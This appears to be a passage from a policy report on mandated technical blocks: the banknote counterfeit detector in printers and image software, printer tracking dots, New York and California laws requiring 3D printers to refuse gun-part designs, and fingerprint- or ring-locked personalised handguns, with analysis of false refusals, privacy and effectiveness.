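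Other complaints were about secrecy. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, said Adobe should have prominently disclosed the technology to its customers, and he wondered how closely the company had been able to examine the code. Some users feared that the program would report them to Adobe or the police. The BIS said the technology could not track anyone's use of a computer, and the CBCDG says independent tests have confirmed that it does not affect privacy. Users had to take much of this on trust because they could not inspect the code. Another security expert, Bruce Schneier, praised the technology.

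Adobe kept the detector despite the anger, probably mainly because few people have any reason to open a detailed image of a banknote. Kevin Connor, who managed Photoshop, said that "the average consumer is never going to encounter this in their daily use". The American seat-belt interlock of the 1970s, by contrast, affected drivers whenever they started their cars, and enough of them objected for Congress to act. A limit can remain in place despite some wrongful refusals if they affect only a small group of people who have another way to get what they need.

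However, Connor's argument was a poor reason for Adobe to say nothing. If hardly anyone would run into the limit, telling customers about it would have done Adobe little harm and might have prevented much of the suspicion.

### Has it reduced counterfeiting?

In early press tests in 2004, Photoshop's detector was easy to get past. This matters less than it would for a limit aimed at professional criminals, because the system mainly stops people who try a home printer on impulse and give up when it doesn't work. It is hard to establish how many such people there are.

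In the United States, the digital share of counterfeits rose steeply before the CDS could have had much effect. Less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected there in 1995 were digitally produced, according to the National Research Council. By 2005 the share was 54%, compared with nearly 35% of counterfeit dollars worldwide. The CDS had reached image software only shortly before, and many people were still using older printers and programs. The 2005 figure therefore shows how large the problem was when the CDS arrived, but provides little evidence of how well it worked.

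The value of counterfeit notes passed in the United States stayed at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year as the share made digitally rose, although Secret Service data put the total at $56 million in the 2005 fiscal year. Digital counterfeits seem largely to have replaced notes made in other ways.

The ECB reports that national centres received 594,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2004, when an average of 8.9 billion genuine notes were in circulation. That is about 67 counterfeits per million genuine notes. In 2024 the ECB counted about 554,000, or 18 per million.

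The counterfeiting rate fell mainly because the number of genuine notes more than tripled. The number of counterfeits fell by only about 7%. Many of the genuine notes are held as savings or outside the euro area, so the rate may be a poor measure of the risk of receiving a fake in a shop.

The CDS also came too late to have stopped the rise in euro counterfeiting. Counterfeiting rose quickly after the notes appeared in 2002, then levelled off at about 50,000 counterfeits a month from the last quarter of 2003. The central banks did not begin distributing the software until around the start of 2004.

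Comparing currencies does not help either. The National Research Council cites an estimate of 5 counterfeits per million US banknotes in 2002. That was far below the euro's rate in 2004, even though the central banks behind both currencies belonged to the CBCDG. The ECB warns that such comparisons are misleading because no other currency circulates in the same way as the euro or has the same mix of denominations.

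Central banks were also improving the notes. From 1990 the United States added features such as watermarks, coloured threads and ink that changes colour with the viewing angle, and the ECB has been introducing a second series of euro notes since 2013. A scanner and printer cannot easily reproduce these features. If fewer people try to print money at home, it may be because the copies look wrong even when the machine prints them.

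Police work also affected counterfeiting figures. Seizures of counterfeit dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, as the Secret Service shut down large operations, particularly in Colombia, and diplomatic pressure reduced production in Bulgaria. These counterfeiters were mostly professional printing businesses, which a block in home printers would hardly have affected.

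To isolate the effect of the CDS, researchers would need to know which products contained it and when. They could then check whether counterfeits from home printers fell faster as people replaced old equipment, using counterfeits from printing presses as a comparison. Outsiders cannot do this because the adopters are secret. A count of refused jobs would also help, but a detector that does not track its users cannot supply one. The central banks may know more than they publish, since the ECB hosts a centre that evaluates new copying equipment and deterrence systems.

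In 2007 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, predicted that opportunist counterfeiters would eventually be able to reproduce everything visible on the flat surface of a note. It looked to features that do not depend on reflected light for longer-term protection.

Counterfeiters still use a wide range of digital imaging hardware and software, according to the ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025). The opinion cites a European Commission document that says the number of counterfeits "remains under control" but warns of high-quality fakes and fake security features for sale online. Some of this trade could come from people who buy finished counterfeits because their printers refuse to make them. It could equally have grown because selling anything illegal online became easier.

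### Tracking dots

Some colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page, too faint for most people to notice, which can encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots help investigators who find a counterfeit banknote to identify the printer that made it, and perhaps its owner through sales records, but they do not stop anyone from printing one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, announced in 2005 that it had decoded the dots from one line of printers.

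Like Remote ID for drones, the dots never block a lawful use, but they help only if the police can trace the printer's owner. They can deter people from printing counterfeit money on their own printers, but only people who know about the dots.

The dots are open to objection because they also appear on lawful pages. A printer may mark an anonymous political leaflet or a whistleblower's document in the same way as a fake banknote, and the printer's owner may not know. Anyone who can decode the dots can use them, including a government that wants to find its critics. A serial number can be enough to link several documents to one machine or to confirm a suspicion about who printed them, even though it doesn't name anyone.

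The CDS is less intrusive than these dots. It examines lawful images too, but according to the central banks it keeps no record of them. Rich wanted limits to keep records for people they wrongly refuse. A designer whom the CDS wrongly refuses hardly needs such records, because the refusal carries no accusation and the designer can go to the central bank instead. For banknotes, blocking the act can therefore protect privacy better than identifying the person afterwards.

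### Why banknotes suit this kind of limit

The central banks had an unusually manageable task. The world has a limited number of banknote designs, and most stay in use for years, so the detector does not need constant updates. A small number of large companies make most printers and copiers, and Adobe was the leading maker of graphics software, so the central banks could reach much of the market by talking to a few firms.

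The central banks could also accept a limit that sometimes failed. The CBCDG describes the CDS as one layer among several, and a counterfeit that gets past it must still fool a shopkeeper or a machine. The ECB says people can detect almost all fake euros by feeling the note, looking at it and tilting it. By contrast, once a drone gets past a geofence, nothing else may stop it from reaching the runway.

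The greatest advantage was that the institutions that wanted machines to recognise banknotes also designed them. They could add a mark that ordinary pictures would almost never contain by chance. Without one, a machine would have to identify banknotes by their general appearance, and would face the same problem as an alcohol sensor in every car. If ten in every million printed images showed banknotes, a detector that wrongly refused one in 1,000 of the others would block about 1,000 harmless jobs to stop those ten.

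A manufacturer that has to rely on appearance can reduce the harm from such errors by choosing a milder response. Thompson reported that researchers at Hewlett-Packard planned to make printers detect colours similar to those in currency and alter them slightly, so that people could easily tell a copy from a real note. If the printer altered an innocent picture by mistake, the user would get slightly wrong colours, which is much less annoying than getting no picture.

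A deliberate mark also leaves less room for disagreement about what the machine should block. A central bank can decide which notes to protect and include the mark when it designs them, whereas DJI had to work out from other people's rules where a drone should not fly. Most dangerous objects carry no such mark. People who design gun parts, for example, have no reason to add one that would make 3D printers refuse to print them.

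## 3D printers that must refuse to make gun parts

In 2026 New York and then California passed laws that could require 3D printers to recognise gun parts by their shape and refuse to print them. Neither requirement is in force yet, and both could fail to take effect if experts never find the technology feasible.

3D printers build objects in thin layers from a digital design. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that the number in use worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and that some now cost only a few hundred dollars. People use them to make toys, artificial limbs, aircraft parts and, in some cases, guns. These home-made weapons are often called ghost guns because they have no serial number for police to trace. Their makers also avoid the background check a licensed dealer would carry out.

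States that restrict ghost guns mostly regulate the people who make them or share the designs, but New York and California decided to regulate the printers as well.

### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to the trade site article *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The law's main rule, published in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bars anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". With this technology, a printer will not start a job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has checked the design file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part.

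The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) cover computer-controlled machines that cut a shape out of solid material as well as those that build it up in layers. Illegal parts include major components, unfinished frames and receivers (the body of a gun), and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

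Only gunsmiths who hold both a state and a federal licence are exempt, and even they need written permission from the attorney general before they buy an unblocked printer. Schools, engineering companies and people selling used printers are not exempt. Gun-industry companies that break the rule face a $5,000 penalty for each printer, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

The ban starts one year after the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services issues rules. Before that, state agencies and the State University of New York have 90 days from the law taking effect to convene a working group, with experts in fields such as 3D printing, AI and firearms regulation. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the division then has nine months to issue the rules. If every step takes as long as the law allows, the ban will start three years after the law takes effect, which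 fits the 2029 start that Lieb reports.

If the working group decides that blocking technology is not feasible, the state does not have to issue any rules until the group concludes otherwise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) hopes for this outcome but complains that the group does not have to work in public or include safeguards for consumers.

### California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2047 (AB 2047) was much stricter in June 2026 than when it became law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version. From December 2029, it would have banned the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology. The state would have kept a list of approved models, and disabling the block to make guns would have been a crime. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators removed all of these provisions over the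 summer.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 26 September. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the duty depend on ASTM International, a non-profit that writes technical standards. Starting no later than July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. One year after that, it becomes illegal in California to sell a printer that does not meet them.

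If the department found a standard in July 2027 and took all the time it is allowed, the duty would begin in mid-2030. A standard published just before July 2029 could delay the duty until about mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the duty may never begin.

The law applies to manufacturers and anyone else who sells a printer or transfers one for payment. It exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, although the department can add other exceptions. Earlier drafts also exempted printers made for engineering and medical companies, but the August amendments, described in Stevenson's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, removed that exemption. Owners can keep the printers they have, but the final text drops the June version's exception for reselling them. The law sets no penalty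 of its own.

The law relies on ASTM to write a standard, which could set a tolerable error rate without demanding perfection. The law's June version would have required limits on both missed gun parts and wrongful refusals. Some people have dismissed the law because it relies on ASTM, and *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) goes too far in predicting that ASTM will never issue a standard because reliable detection is impossible. But someone still has to show that a detector can meet a limit users would accept. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) described the standard as still unwritten in October, and ASTM does not appear to have published one by early December.

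### What a detector would compare

*C3PO* (2018), a research project on detecting weapons in 3D printing, outlines the stages of a print job. The designer's file describes the surface of the object. Software called a slicer divides that shape into layers and turns them into a long list of movements, which the printer's firmware then carries out.

The simplest detector would look for exact copies of known gun files. It would rarely block a harmless design but would miss any gun design not on its list. Both states want detectors that catch more than exact copies. Lieb describes a method that measures the shape, dimensions and structure of a design, compares them with a library of gun parts, and refuses the job if the match is too close. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compares this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph. The New York law lets the state build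 such a library from gun files and scans of seized weapons, and share it with developers under safeguards.

The check could run in the printer's firmware, which would keep designs private and let the printer work offline. But the firmware receives movement instructions, so the detector would first have to work out what shape they produce, and *C3PO* notes that the files containing them are usually huge. A printer that stayed offline would also miss updates to the library.

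A check in the preparation software would be easier, because the software has the original shape and runs on a more powerful computer. It could also work offline. The check is a hard block only if the printer rejects jobs from any other program. Under one option in the June version of AB 2047, a printer would have accepted jobs from only one program, which could be the manufacturer's own. Owners who preferred another program could no longer use it, and they would depend on the manufacturer to keep the approved one working.

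A remote server could hold the latest library and run the most demanding comparisons. But users would have to send every design, including unreleased products and private artwork, to someone else, and could not print when the connection or the server was down.

*C3PO* also considers putting three cameras inside the printer to watch the object take shape. This avoids having to interpret the file, but the printer would have made part of the object before the cameras could recognise it. Cameras alone would not satisfy either law, because both require a check of the file before printing starts.

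Supporters say that the technology already exists. Lieb quotes an employee of Physna, an Ohio company that develops shape-search software, who said the technology was "ready to be applied to this problem". Physna could gain customers from the laws, so the claim should be tested. A detector also has to do more than find similar shapes, because it must decide whether each one is a gun part or something harmless.

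No one appears to have published a test of a detector on a large sample of ordinary print jobs. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) describes an early laboratory test of a neural network trained to sort pictures of objects into ten classes. Four were guns, and the other six included toy guns and other gun-like objects. The network put 98.16% of the pictures in the right class. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so a new detector should do better on the same pictures. But a detector in a real printer has to handle whatever people design, and a single gun part may look much less like a gun than a complete weapon does.

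### How many refusals would be correct?

Gun parts are probably much rarer among print jobs than drunk drivers are on weekend roads, so a gun-part detector's refusals could be mistaken far more often than an alcohol sensor's. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose people try to print a million objects, ten of which are gun parts, and a detector catches 90% of gun parts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It would stop nine gun parts, miss one, and block about 1,000 harmless objects. About 0.9% of its refusals (nine of roughly 1,009) would be correct.

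In general, if p is the share of jobs that are gun parts, s is the share of gun parts that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly refuses, then

share of refusals that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The result depends heavily on p and f. The first row of the table shows the example, and each later row changes one of its assumptions.

| Gun parts per million jobs | Share of gun parts caught | Share of harmless jobs refused | Gun parts stopped | Harmless jobs refused | Correct refusals |
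|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Catching every gun part barely changes the share of refusals that are correct, while reducing wrongful refusals raises it a lot. But if ten jobs in a million are gun parts, the detector can wrongly refuse only about one harmless job in 110,000 if half its refusals are to be correct. The 2018 test had an error rate of 1.84%. Some of those errors may have confused one gun with another, so the figure is not a rate of wrongful refusal. A detector that did wrongly refuse 1.84% of harmless jobs would refuse about 18,400 in a million.

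The calculation does not settle whether the laws are worthwhile. In the first example, a harmless job has a one in 1,000 chance of refusal, so a school that printed 20 objects a week for 50 weeks would expect about one wrongful refusal a year. Many people would accept that to stop nine gun parts. But someone who designs pipe fittings might face refusals every week, while someone who prints toy dinosaurs might never see one.

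A refusal would also be very poor evidence of a crime. If printers reported refusals to the police, officers in the first example would investigate more than 100 innocent people for every person printing a gun part. The printer provisions of the two laws do not require such reports. A manufacturer could have staff review refused designs and release the harmless ones, but strangers would then see customers' private work.

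If the block deterred people from trying to print guns, gun parts would make up a smaller share of print jobs, and an even larger share of refusals would be wrongful. A low share of correct refusals could therefore mean that a detector is useless or that it has deterred most people who would have tried to print guns. The laws define blocking technology as a hard block and include no override for wrongly refused jobs, so the rules and standards will need to address wrongful refusals.

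### The case for stopping guns at the source

Supporters point to the growth in ghost guns. American police sent about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities for tracing in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that investigators linked the guns traced over those seven years to 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent crimes.

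These totals include guns assembled from kits, and the federal report does not give the number that came from printers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2047, cited a 1,000% rise in recoveries of printed guns between 2020 and 2024. The figure comes from a report by Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that sponsored her bill and backed New York's law. A small starting number can produce a large percentage rise, and police may also have become better at recognising printed guns.

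Recoveries of ghost guns of all kinds at California crime scenes have fallen by 37% since 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). That happened without any block in printers, so other measures may be working. Restrictions on kits may also have pushed some people towards printing. A 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, required serial numbers on kits.

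Making guns without a licence is already illegal in California. David Tobin, who makes videos about 3D printing and campaigned against AB 2047, argues that the state should enforce the laws it has. Everytown replies that those laws only prohibit and deter, while a block in the printer could stop the gun from being made. Police usually find a home workshop after it has produced weapons. In February 2026 they arrested a San Jose teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom.

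A block could prevent some of this without stopping every expert. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, explains that supporters are betting that most would-be gun makers will give up if their printer refuses. That is a reasonable hope for a curious teenager who has downloaded a file, but less so for some of the other cases that Everytown cites. In one, police seized more than 165 guns from a 22-year-old in Santa Rosa. Someone producing guns on that scale has a strong reason to find another way to make them.

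Manufacturers could add a block without waiting for the law. In June, 20 prosecutors asked three large printer companies, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to put one in every printer they sell in the United States, according to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026). The letter also asked for meetings, which suggests the companies had not yet agreed. Barros Farrar expects the size of the New York and California markets to push manufacturers towards one design for all states.

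### Limiting a general-purpose machine

Security expert Bruce Schneier, who praised the banknote detector in 2004, thinks the limit on 3D printers will fail. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he says he understands the goal but compares the plan to digital rights management, the software designed to stop people copying films and music. Both are attempts to prevent a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. The machine will follow any instructions it can read, and the limit is just more software on a device controlled by the person it is meant to stop.

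Supporters can answer that photocopiers and computers are general-purpose machines too, and that the block on copying banknotes has lasted for more than 20 years. But gun parts, unlike banknotes, carry no mark put there for machines to detect. Failure is also more serious with guns, because one person who gets past a printer's block could make dozens of working weapons.

The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement. The electronics company Adafruit argues that printers follow instructions and do not understand what they are making. That is true of current printers, but a detector would be separate software that would only need to measure a shape.

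The more serious difficulty is that harmless objects can have the same shape as gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF gives pipes and wall hooks as examples. If the threshold for a match is strict enough to allow these objects, the detector will miss more gun parts. Even better shape recognition cannot distinguish between identical parts that their owners intend to use differently.

Owners of open-source printers can change the firmware and choose from many programs for preparing designs. A block would therefore do little unless the printer prevented owners from replacing it, which would end much of what makes these printers open. EFF argued that the June version's criminal penalty would effectively have outlawed independent open-source firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Legislators removed the penalty, which helps owners, but sellers may still need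 to show that their printers resist changes. The June version had asked the state to consider designs compatible with open-source printers, but the final law leaves this question to ASTM and the department.

Locking a printer to its manufacturer's software could also help the manufacturer by keeping customers from switching to a rival's program. EFF warns that print blocking will stifle competition. Small companies would have to pay for a detector and testing, which the California Rifle & Pistol Association expects to raise prices. Large manufacturers can spread those costs over many more printers.

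Educators are divided. Critics worry about the effect on schools, which use printers to teach design and engineering. But according to Everytown, the California Federation of Teachers and the San Diego County School Boards Association supported the California bill. They may worry more about a student bringing a printed gun to school than about a printer occasionally blocking a school project.

EFF calls the New York requirement "surveillance and censorship". Any detector has to examine every design, but it does not have to record designs or send them anywhere, so "surveillance" describes a check on a remote server much better than one inside the printer. The printer provisions of both laws let manufacturers choose a server. Requiring the check to run locally and keep no copies would address much of the objection, but the detector would be weaker and slower to update.

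Critics also fear that the list of forbidden objects will grow. Barros Farrar mentions spare parts, fan art, protest symbols and the whistles that people printed for demonstrations against immigration enforcement. She notes that there are no current plans to go beyond firearms, and New York's law authorises a library of gun files only. Adding other objects to that library would require a change in the law, but a manufacturer could add them to its own list with just a software update.

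### Speech and gun rights

American courts treat some computer code as speech, so under the First Amendment manufacturers could object to being forced to include particular code, and users could object to having their designs blocked. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis found it unclear whether either objection would succeed.

Recent rulings on gun files favour the states. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld New Jersey's action against Defense Distributed, a company that published files for printing guns. It held that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional code. A federal court in Florida then relied on the same reasoning in a case about an earlier California law. But those cases were about files for making guns. An artist whose printer wrongly refused to make a sculpture would have a better claim that the state had restricted expression.

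New York's law also restricts possessing and sharing the files. EFF says legislators reduced the most serious charges from felonies to misdemeanours and protected people who share a file if they reasonably believe the recipient will not print an illegal part. It is less clear whether that protection covers someone who has a file and intends to share it, and this uncertainty could affect journalists and researchers.

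Gun-rights groups add that Americans have always been free to make their own weapons. The California Rifle & Pistol Association argues that AB 2047 conflicts with the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, which requires gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition. According to the committee's analysis, there is little risk because the bill regulates the sale of machines, not guns. The Second Amendment Foundation, which took part in the Defense Distributed case, told States Newsroom that it was watching new laws and choosing cases to bring. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either printer requirement.

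### Where gun makers might go instead

People who want an untraceable gun have substitutes, as people who misused OxyContin did. Millions of printers already in use have no block, and most states have no plans to require one. New York's law also covers computer-controlled cutting machines, which closes off one alternative. California's AB 2047 covers only 3D printers, which state law lists separately from cutting machines.

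Ordinary guns are another substitute for printed ones. EFF says that people nearly always commit gun violence with commercial firearms. If so, even a perfect block on printing gun parts would have only a small effect on total gun violence. It could still prevent shootings by people who cannot easily get a commercial gun, such as teenagers without criminal contacts.

New York may be able to measure the effect better than regulators could with drones. Its law also requires police agencies to report to the state any printed guns they recover. If that reporting begins promptly, the state could have two or more years of figures from before the block takes effect. Researchers could then compare New York with states that don't require the block, if police there also count printed guns separately from those made from kits.

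## Handguns that fire only for an authorised user

A personalised handgun, often called a smart gun, only has to recognise the few people allowed to fire it, whereas a 3D printer that blocks gun parts has to tell dangerous shapes from harmless ones. Engineers have worked on smart guns since the 1990s, but hardly any reached American buyers before 2024.

People already secure ordinary guns with external locks, such as trigger locks, cables that stop the gun from loading or firing, and lockable boxes. These are cheap and work with existing guns, but the owner has to lock the gun up again after every use. A personalised handgun has a built-in lock that checks the user each time someone picks up the gun.

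Some models check for a paired object, such as a ring or watch that sends a short-range radio signal. Others check a fingerprint or a face. A ring is simple and works with gloves on, but anyone who takes the ring can fire the gun. A fingerprint is harder for someone else to use, but the sensor may misread it.

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) reports that three models are on sale in the United States. The board decides which handguns dealers may sell in Maryland. It approved the second of the three in June 2026, according to minutes published with the Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting*.

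| Gun | What it checks | Price | Status in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint and face | From $1,499 | Approved December 2024 |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, with a PIN code and Bluetooth | $994.99 | Approved June 2026 |
| Free State Sentry | Ring worn by the user | $1,895 to $3,495 | Not submitted by mid-2026 |

All three companies are small. The major gun manufacturers Colt, Remington and FN once said they were working on personalised handguns, but the board believes they have stopped.

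### Refusing the owner or firing for a stranger

A personalised handgun can fail to fire for its owner (a wrongful refusal) or fire for a stranger. A stricter fingerprint or face check causes more wrongful refusals, as does a stricter alcohol sensor in a car.

Adding a second sensor can reduce wrongful refusals. Suppose a fingerprint reader fails to recognise the owner 5% of the time, a camera fails 2% of the time, and either can unlock the gun. If the failures are unrelated, the gun refuses its owner only when both sensors fail:

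0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 attempts

But a stranger now has two chances of being accepted. If each sensor wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, the gun will accept about two in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and real failures may not be independent. For example, someone who grabs the gun during a break-in may have sweaty hands and also hold it at an angle that hides their face from the camera.

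Buyers worry most that the gun will fail to fire for them. Most people who keep a handgun for defence will never fire it at anyone, but those who have to could die if it fails. A safe can keep strangers away from an ordinary gun, but an owner whose gun does not fire may have nothing to use instead. A Bearing Arms columnist likes the concept but argues that no one can accept a gun that fires only most of the time (*The Real Issue With Smart Guns That Media Keeps Missing*, 2025).

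Police have the same concern. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies*, a 2013 study by the US government's National Institute of Justice, reports that law enforcement considered reliability the most important issue. A personalised gun could save an officer if an attacker grabbed it, but it could also fail when the officer needed it.

Ordinary guns jam too, so the relevant measure is how many extra failures the electronics cause. No independent figure appears to exist, and the Maryland board knows of no public evaluation of the technology since the 2013 review. Parents of a small child might accept some extra failures, because their child could find the gun on any day, but they would need to know roughly how many to expect.

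### New Jersey's mandate

New Jersey passed its Childproof Handgun Law in 2002 to encourage companies to develop personalised handguns. Its sponsors, Loretta Weinberg and Richard Codey, hoped to reduce accidental shootings, suicides and crimes with stolen guns. The law would have required dealers in the state to switch entirely to personalised handguns within 30 months of one going on sale anywhere in the United States, according to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence.

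That gave opponents a strong reason to prevent the first sale. In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to bring the iP1, a .22 calibre pistol that worked with a radio watch, to the American market. The Trace reports that two gun shops announced plans to carry it, and both faced boycotts and death threats. As far as the Maryland board knows, Armatix never sold the gun in the United States.

The iP1 would not have triggered the mandate anyway. In late 2014, too late to help the two shops, New Jersey's attorney general found that it did not meet the legal definition of a personalised handgun, because anyone could fire it if it was within ten inches (25 centimetres) of the watch. NRA-ILA (2014), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), welcomed the finding and told New Jersey gun owners they could "breathe a sigh of relief".

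Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control, notes that the mandate was law from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect, because the state never found a commercially available gun that qualified. Weinberg came to believe that her law was holding the technology back, and spent years trying to change it.

People who disagree about much else now support the claim that the mandate backfired. *Duct Tape Can't Fix This Mandate*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, says that gun owners oppose mandates, not the technology. Margot Hirsch, whose foundation promotes technology to reduce gun violence, told The Trace that the bill "was well-intentioned, but it didn't work". The Maryland board points out that it had almost nothing to report for years, and that progress began around the time New Jersey repealed the mandate.

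The timing suggests that the mandate held the technology back, but it was not the only obstacle. The National Institute of Justice describes a 1998 shotgun that checked whether the user was wearing a ring. Its maker, iGun, had parts for about 50 units but shelved the project after market research found limited demand, four years before New Jersey acted. Biofire was founded in 2016, while the mandate was still in force, so the law did not deter every investor. No major manufacturer has publicly returned to the technology since the repeal. Better and cheaper sensors may also explain some of the recent progress. The threats against dealers are the most direct evidence that the mandate did harm, because opponents made them to stop it from taking effect.

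The problem was largely in what triggered New Jersey's law. The first company to sell a handgun that fires only for an authorised user would have caused every ordinary handgun to be removed from the state's shops, including those its own customers wanted to buy. Weinberg compared the law to requirements for seat belts and airbags, but a requirement with a fixed start date cannot be stopped by keeping one product off the market. California's law on 3D printers has a milder version of the same weakness, because its duty depends on somebody publishing a technical standard.

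### The weaker law of 2019

New Jersey replaced the mandate in July 2019. *NJ S101* (New Jersey Legislature, 2019) creates a seven-member Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission to set standards and keep a roster of approved guns. Dealers can still sell ordinary handguns, but each must offer at least one approved model within 60 days of the first gun joining the roster.

According to Giffords, dealers must also display the roster and a sign explaining what personalised handguns do. A shop that sells its last personalised handgun has 21 days to order another. The fine is up to $500 for a first offence and up to $1,000 for a second, and a third can lead to a six-month suspension of the dealer's licence.

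The financial burden would be small. The Trace reports that the state has more than 300 gun shops. If 300 shops each stocked one gun at Biofire's price of about $1,500, the guns would cost about $450,000 in total at retail. The objection to the new law is therefore mostly about being forced to stock a gun, and about what a legislature might require next.

The commission has moved slowly. Governor Murphy announced four of its members almost two years after the law passed (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021), and The Trace found that it began meeting only in 2022.

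In June 2023 the Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission adopted nine criteria, listed in its *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023). The gun must be "reasonably resistant" to firing by anyone but an authorised user, and its personalised features must be permanent and not readily deactivated. It must also not go off if mishandled.

The ninth criterion requires the manufacturer, or its authorised distributor or dealer, to submit the gun or consent to its submission. A manufacturer can therefore keep its gun off the roster, and Biofire has said it will. If no other company applies, the duty to stock a personalised gun will never begin.

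When the criteria came out, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General said in *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023) that the state would next design test methods and an application process. The office's web page for the commission, *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, still describes that process as under development and lists only the 2023 criteria. More than seven years after the law passed, the state does not appear to have approved any guns.

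### The Biofire gun

Biofire, a Colorado company, designed its 9mm pistol for home defence. Its founder described the gun to a Massachusetts commission in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (Kloepfer, 2025). A fingerprint sensor and a face-recognition camera check whoever picks it up, and the gun locks again as soon as it leaves an authorised user's hand. The owner can authorise up to four other people and revoke their access at any time.

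Most earlier designs added a lock to an ordinary firing mechanism. In Biofire's gun, the trigger has no mechanical link to the firing pin, and electronics control whether each pull fires a shot. Kloepfer argues that this makes the gun harder to tamper with, because there is no separate lock to remove.

The gun has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS. It encrypts the fingerprints and faces it stores, and Kloepfer says even Biofire cannot read them. This protects the owner's privacy and prevents anyone from disabling the gun remotely. Even the company and the police cannot switch off a stolen gun, though it should already be locked.

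Biofire unveiled its smart gun in April 2023 and delivered the first ones to customers in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). The company's announcement, reprinted in Shooting News Weekly's *A Milestone Passed*, called them the first production guns. Kloepfer later described 2024 as a year of final testing and "limited beta production", with full production due in 2025, so Biofire probably delivered few guns at first.

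By April 2025 Biofire had taken thousands of deposits. These show interest but commit customers to very little, since the deposit Biofire asked for in 2024 was $149 and refundable. Kloepfer said the gun was approved for sale in all 50 states. California had added it to its handgun roster and certified it as a firearm safety device, which Kloepfer says no gun had achieved before. As of mid-2026 the company was selling the gun only through its own website and had not disclosed how many it had sold.

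Maryland's approval is limited evidence of the gun's quality, because the board checked the gun against the state's ordinary criteria for handguns and did not judge how well it recognises people. The board emphasised that approval did not mean the gun was safer or better than any other.

Kloepfer opposes any law that would require people to buy or sell personalised guns. He argues that a mandate would amount to a ban on handguns, because Biofire has one model and could not supply a whole state. He would accept tax credits and rebates, and wants safe-storage laws to recognise personalised guns. Biofire would benefit from these policies, but it opposes mandates even though one could give it a temporary monopoly. The company seems to think it would lose more by angering gun owners than it would gain.

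### How well the locks hold

External locks did badly in early tests. Around 2000 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested 32 kinds of gun lock and opened 30 without a key. In 2001 the gun industry's trade association recalled about 400,000 locks that a safety campaign had distributed. A poor lock may still keep a gun from a toddler, but a teenager has more strength, skill and time to get past it.

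The iP1 also failed. In 2017 *Wired* reported that a security researcher had made the gun fire without its watch nearby, and had also prevented it from firing when the watch was present. The Trace called the gun "an unmitigated failure". These findings apply to one design and do not prove that every personalised gun is weak, but they show why a manufacturer's assurance is not enough.

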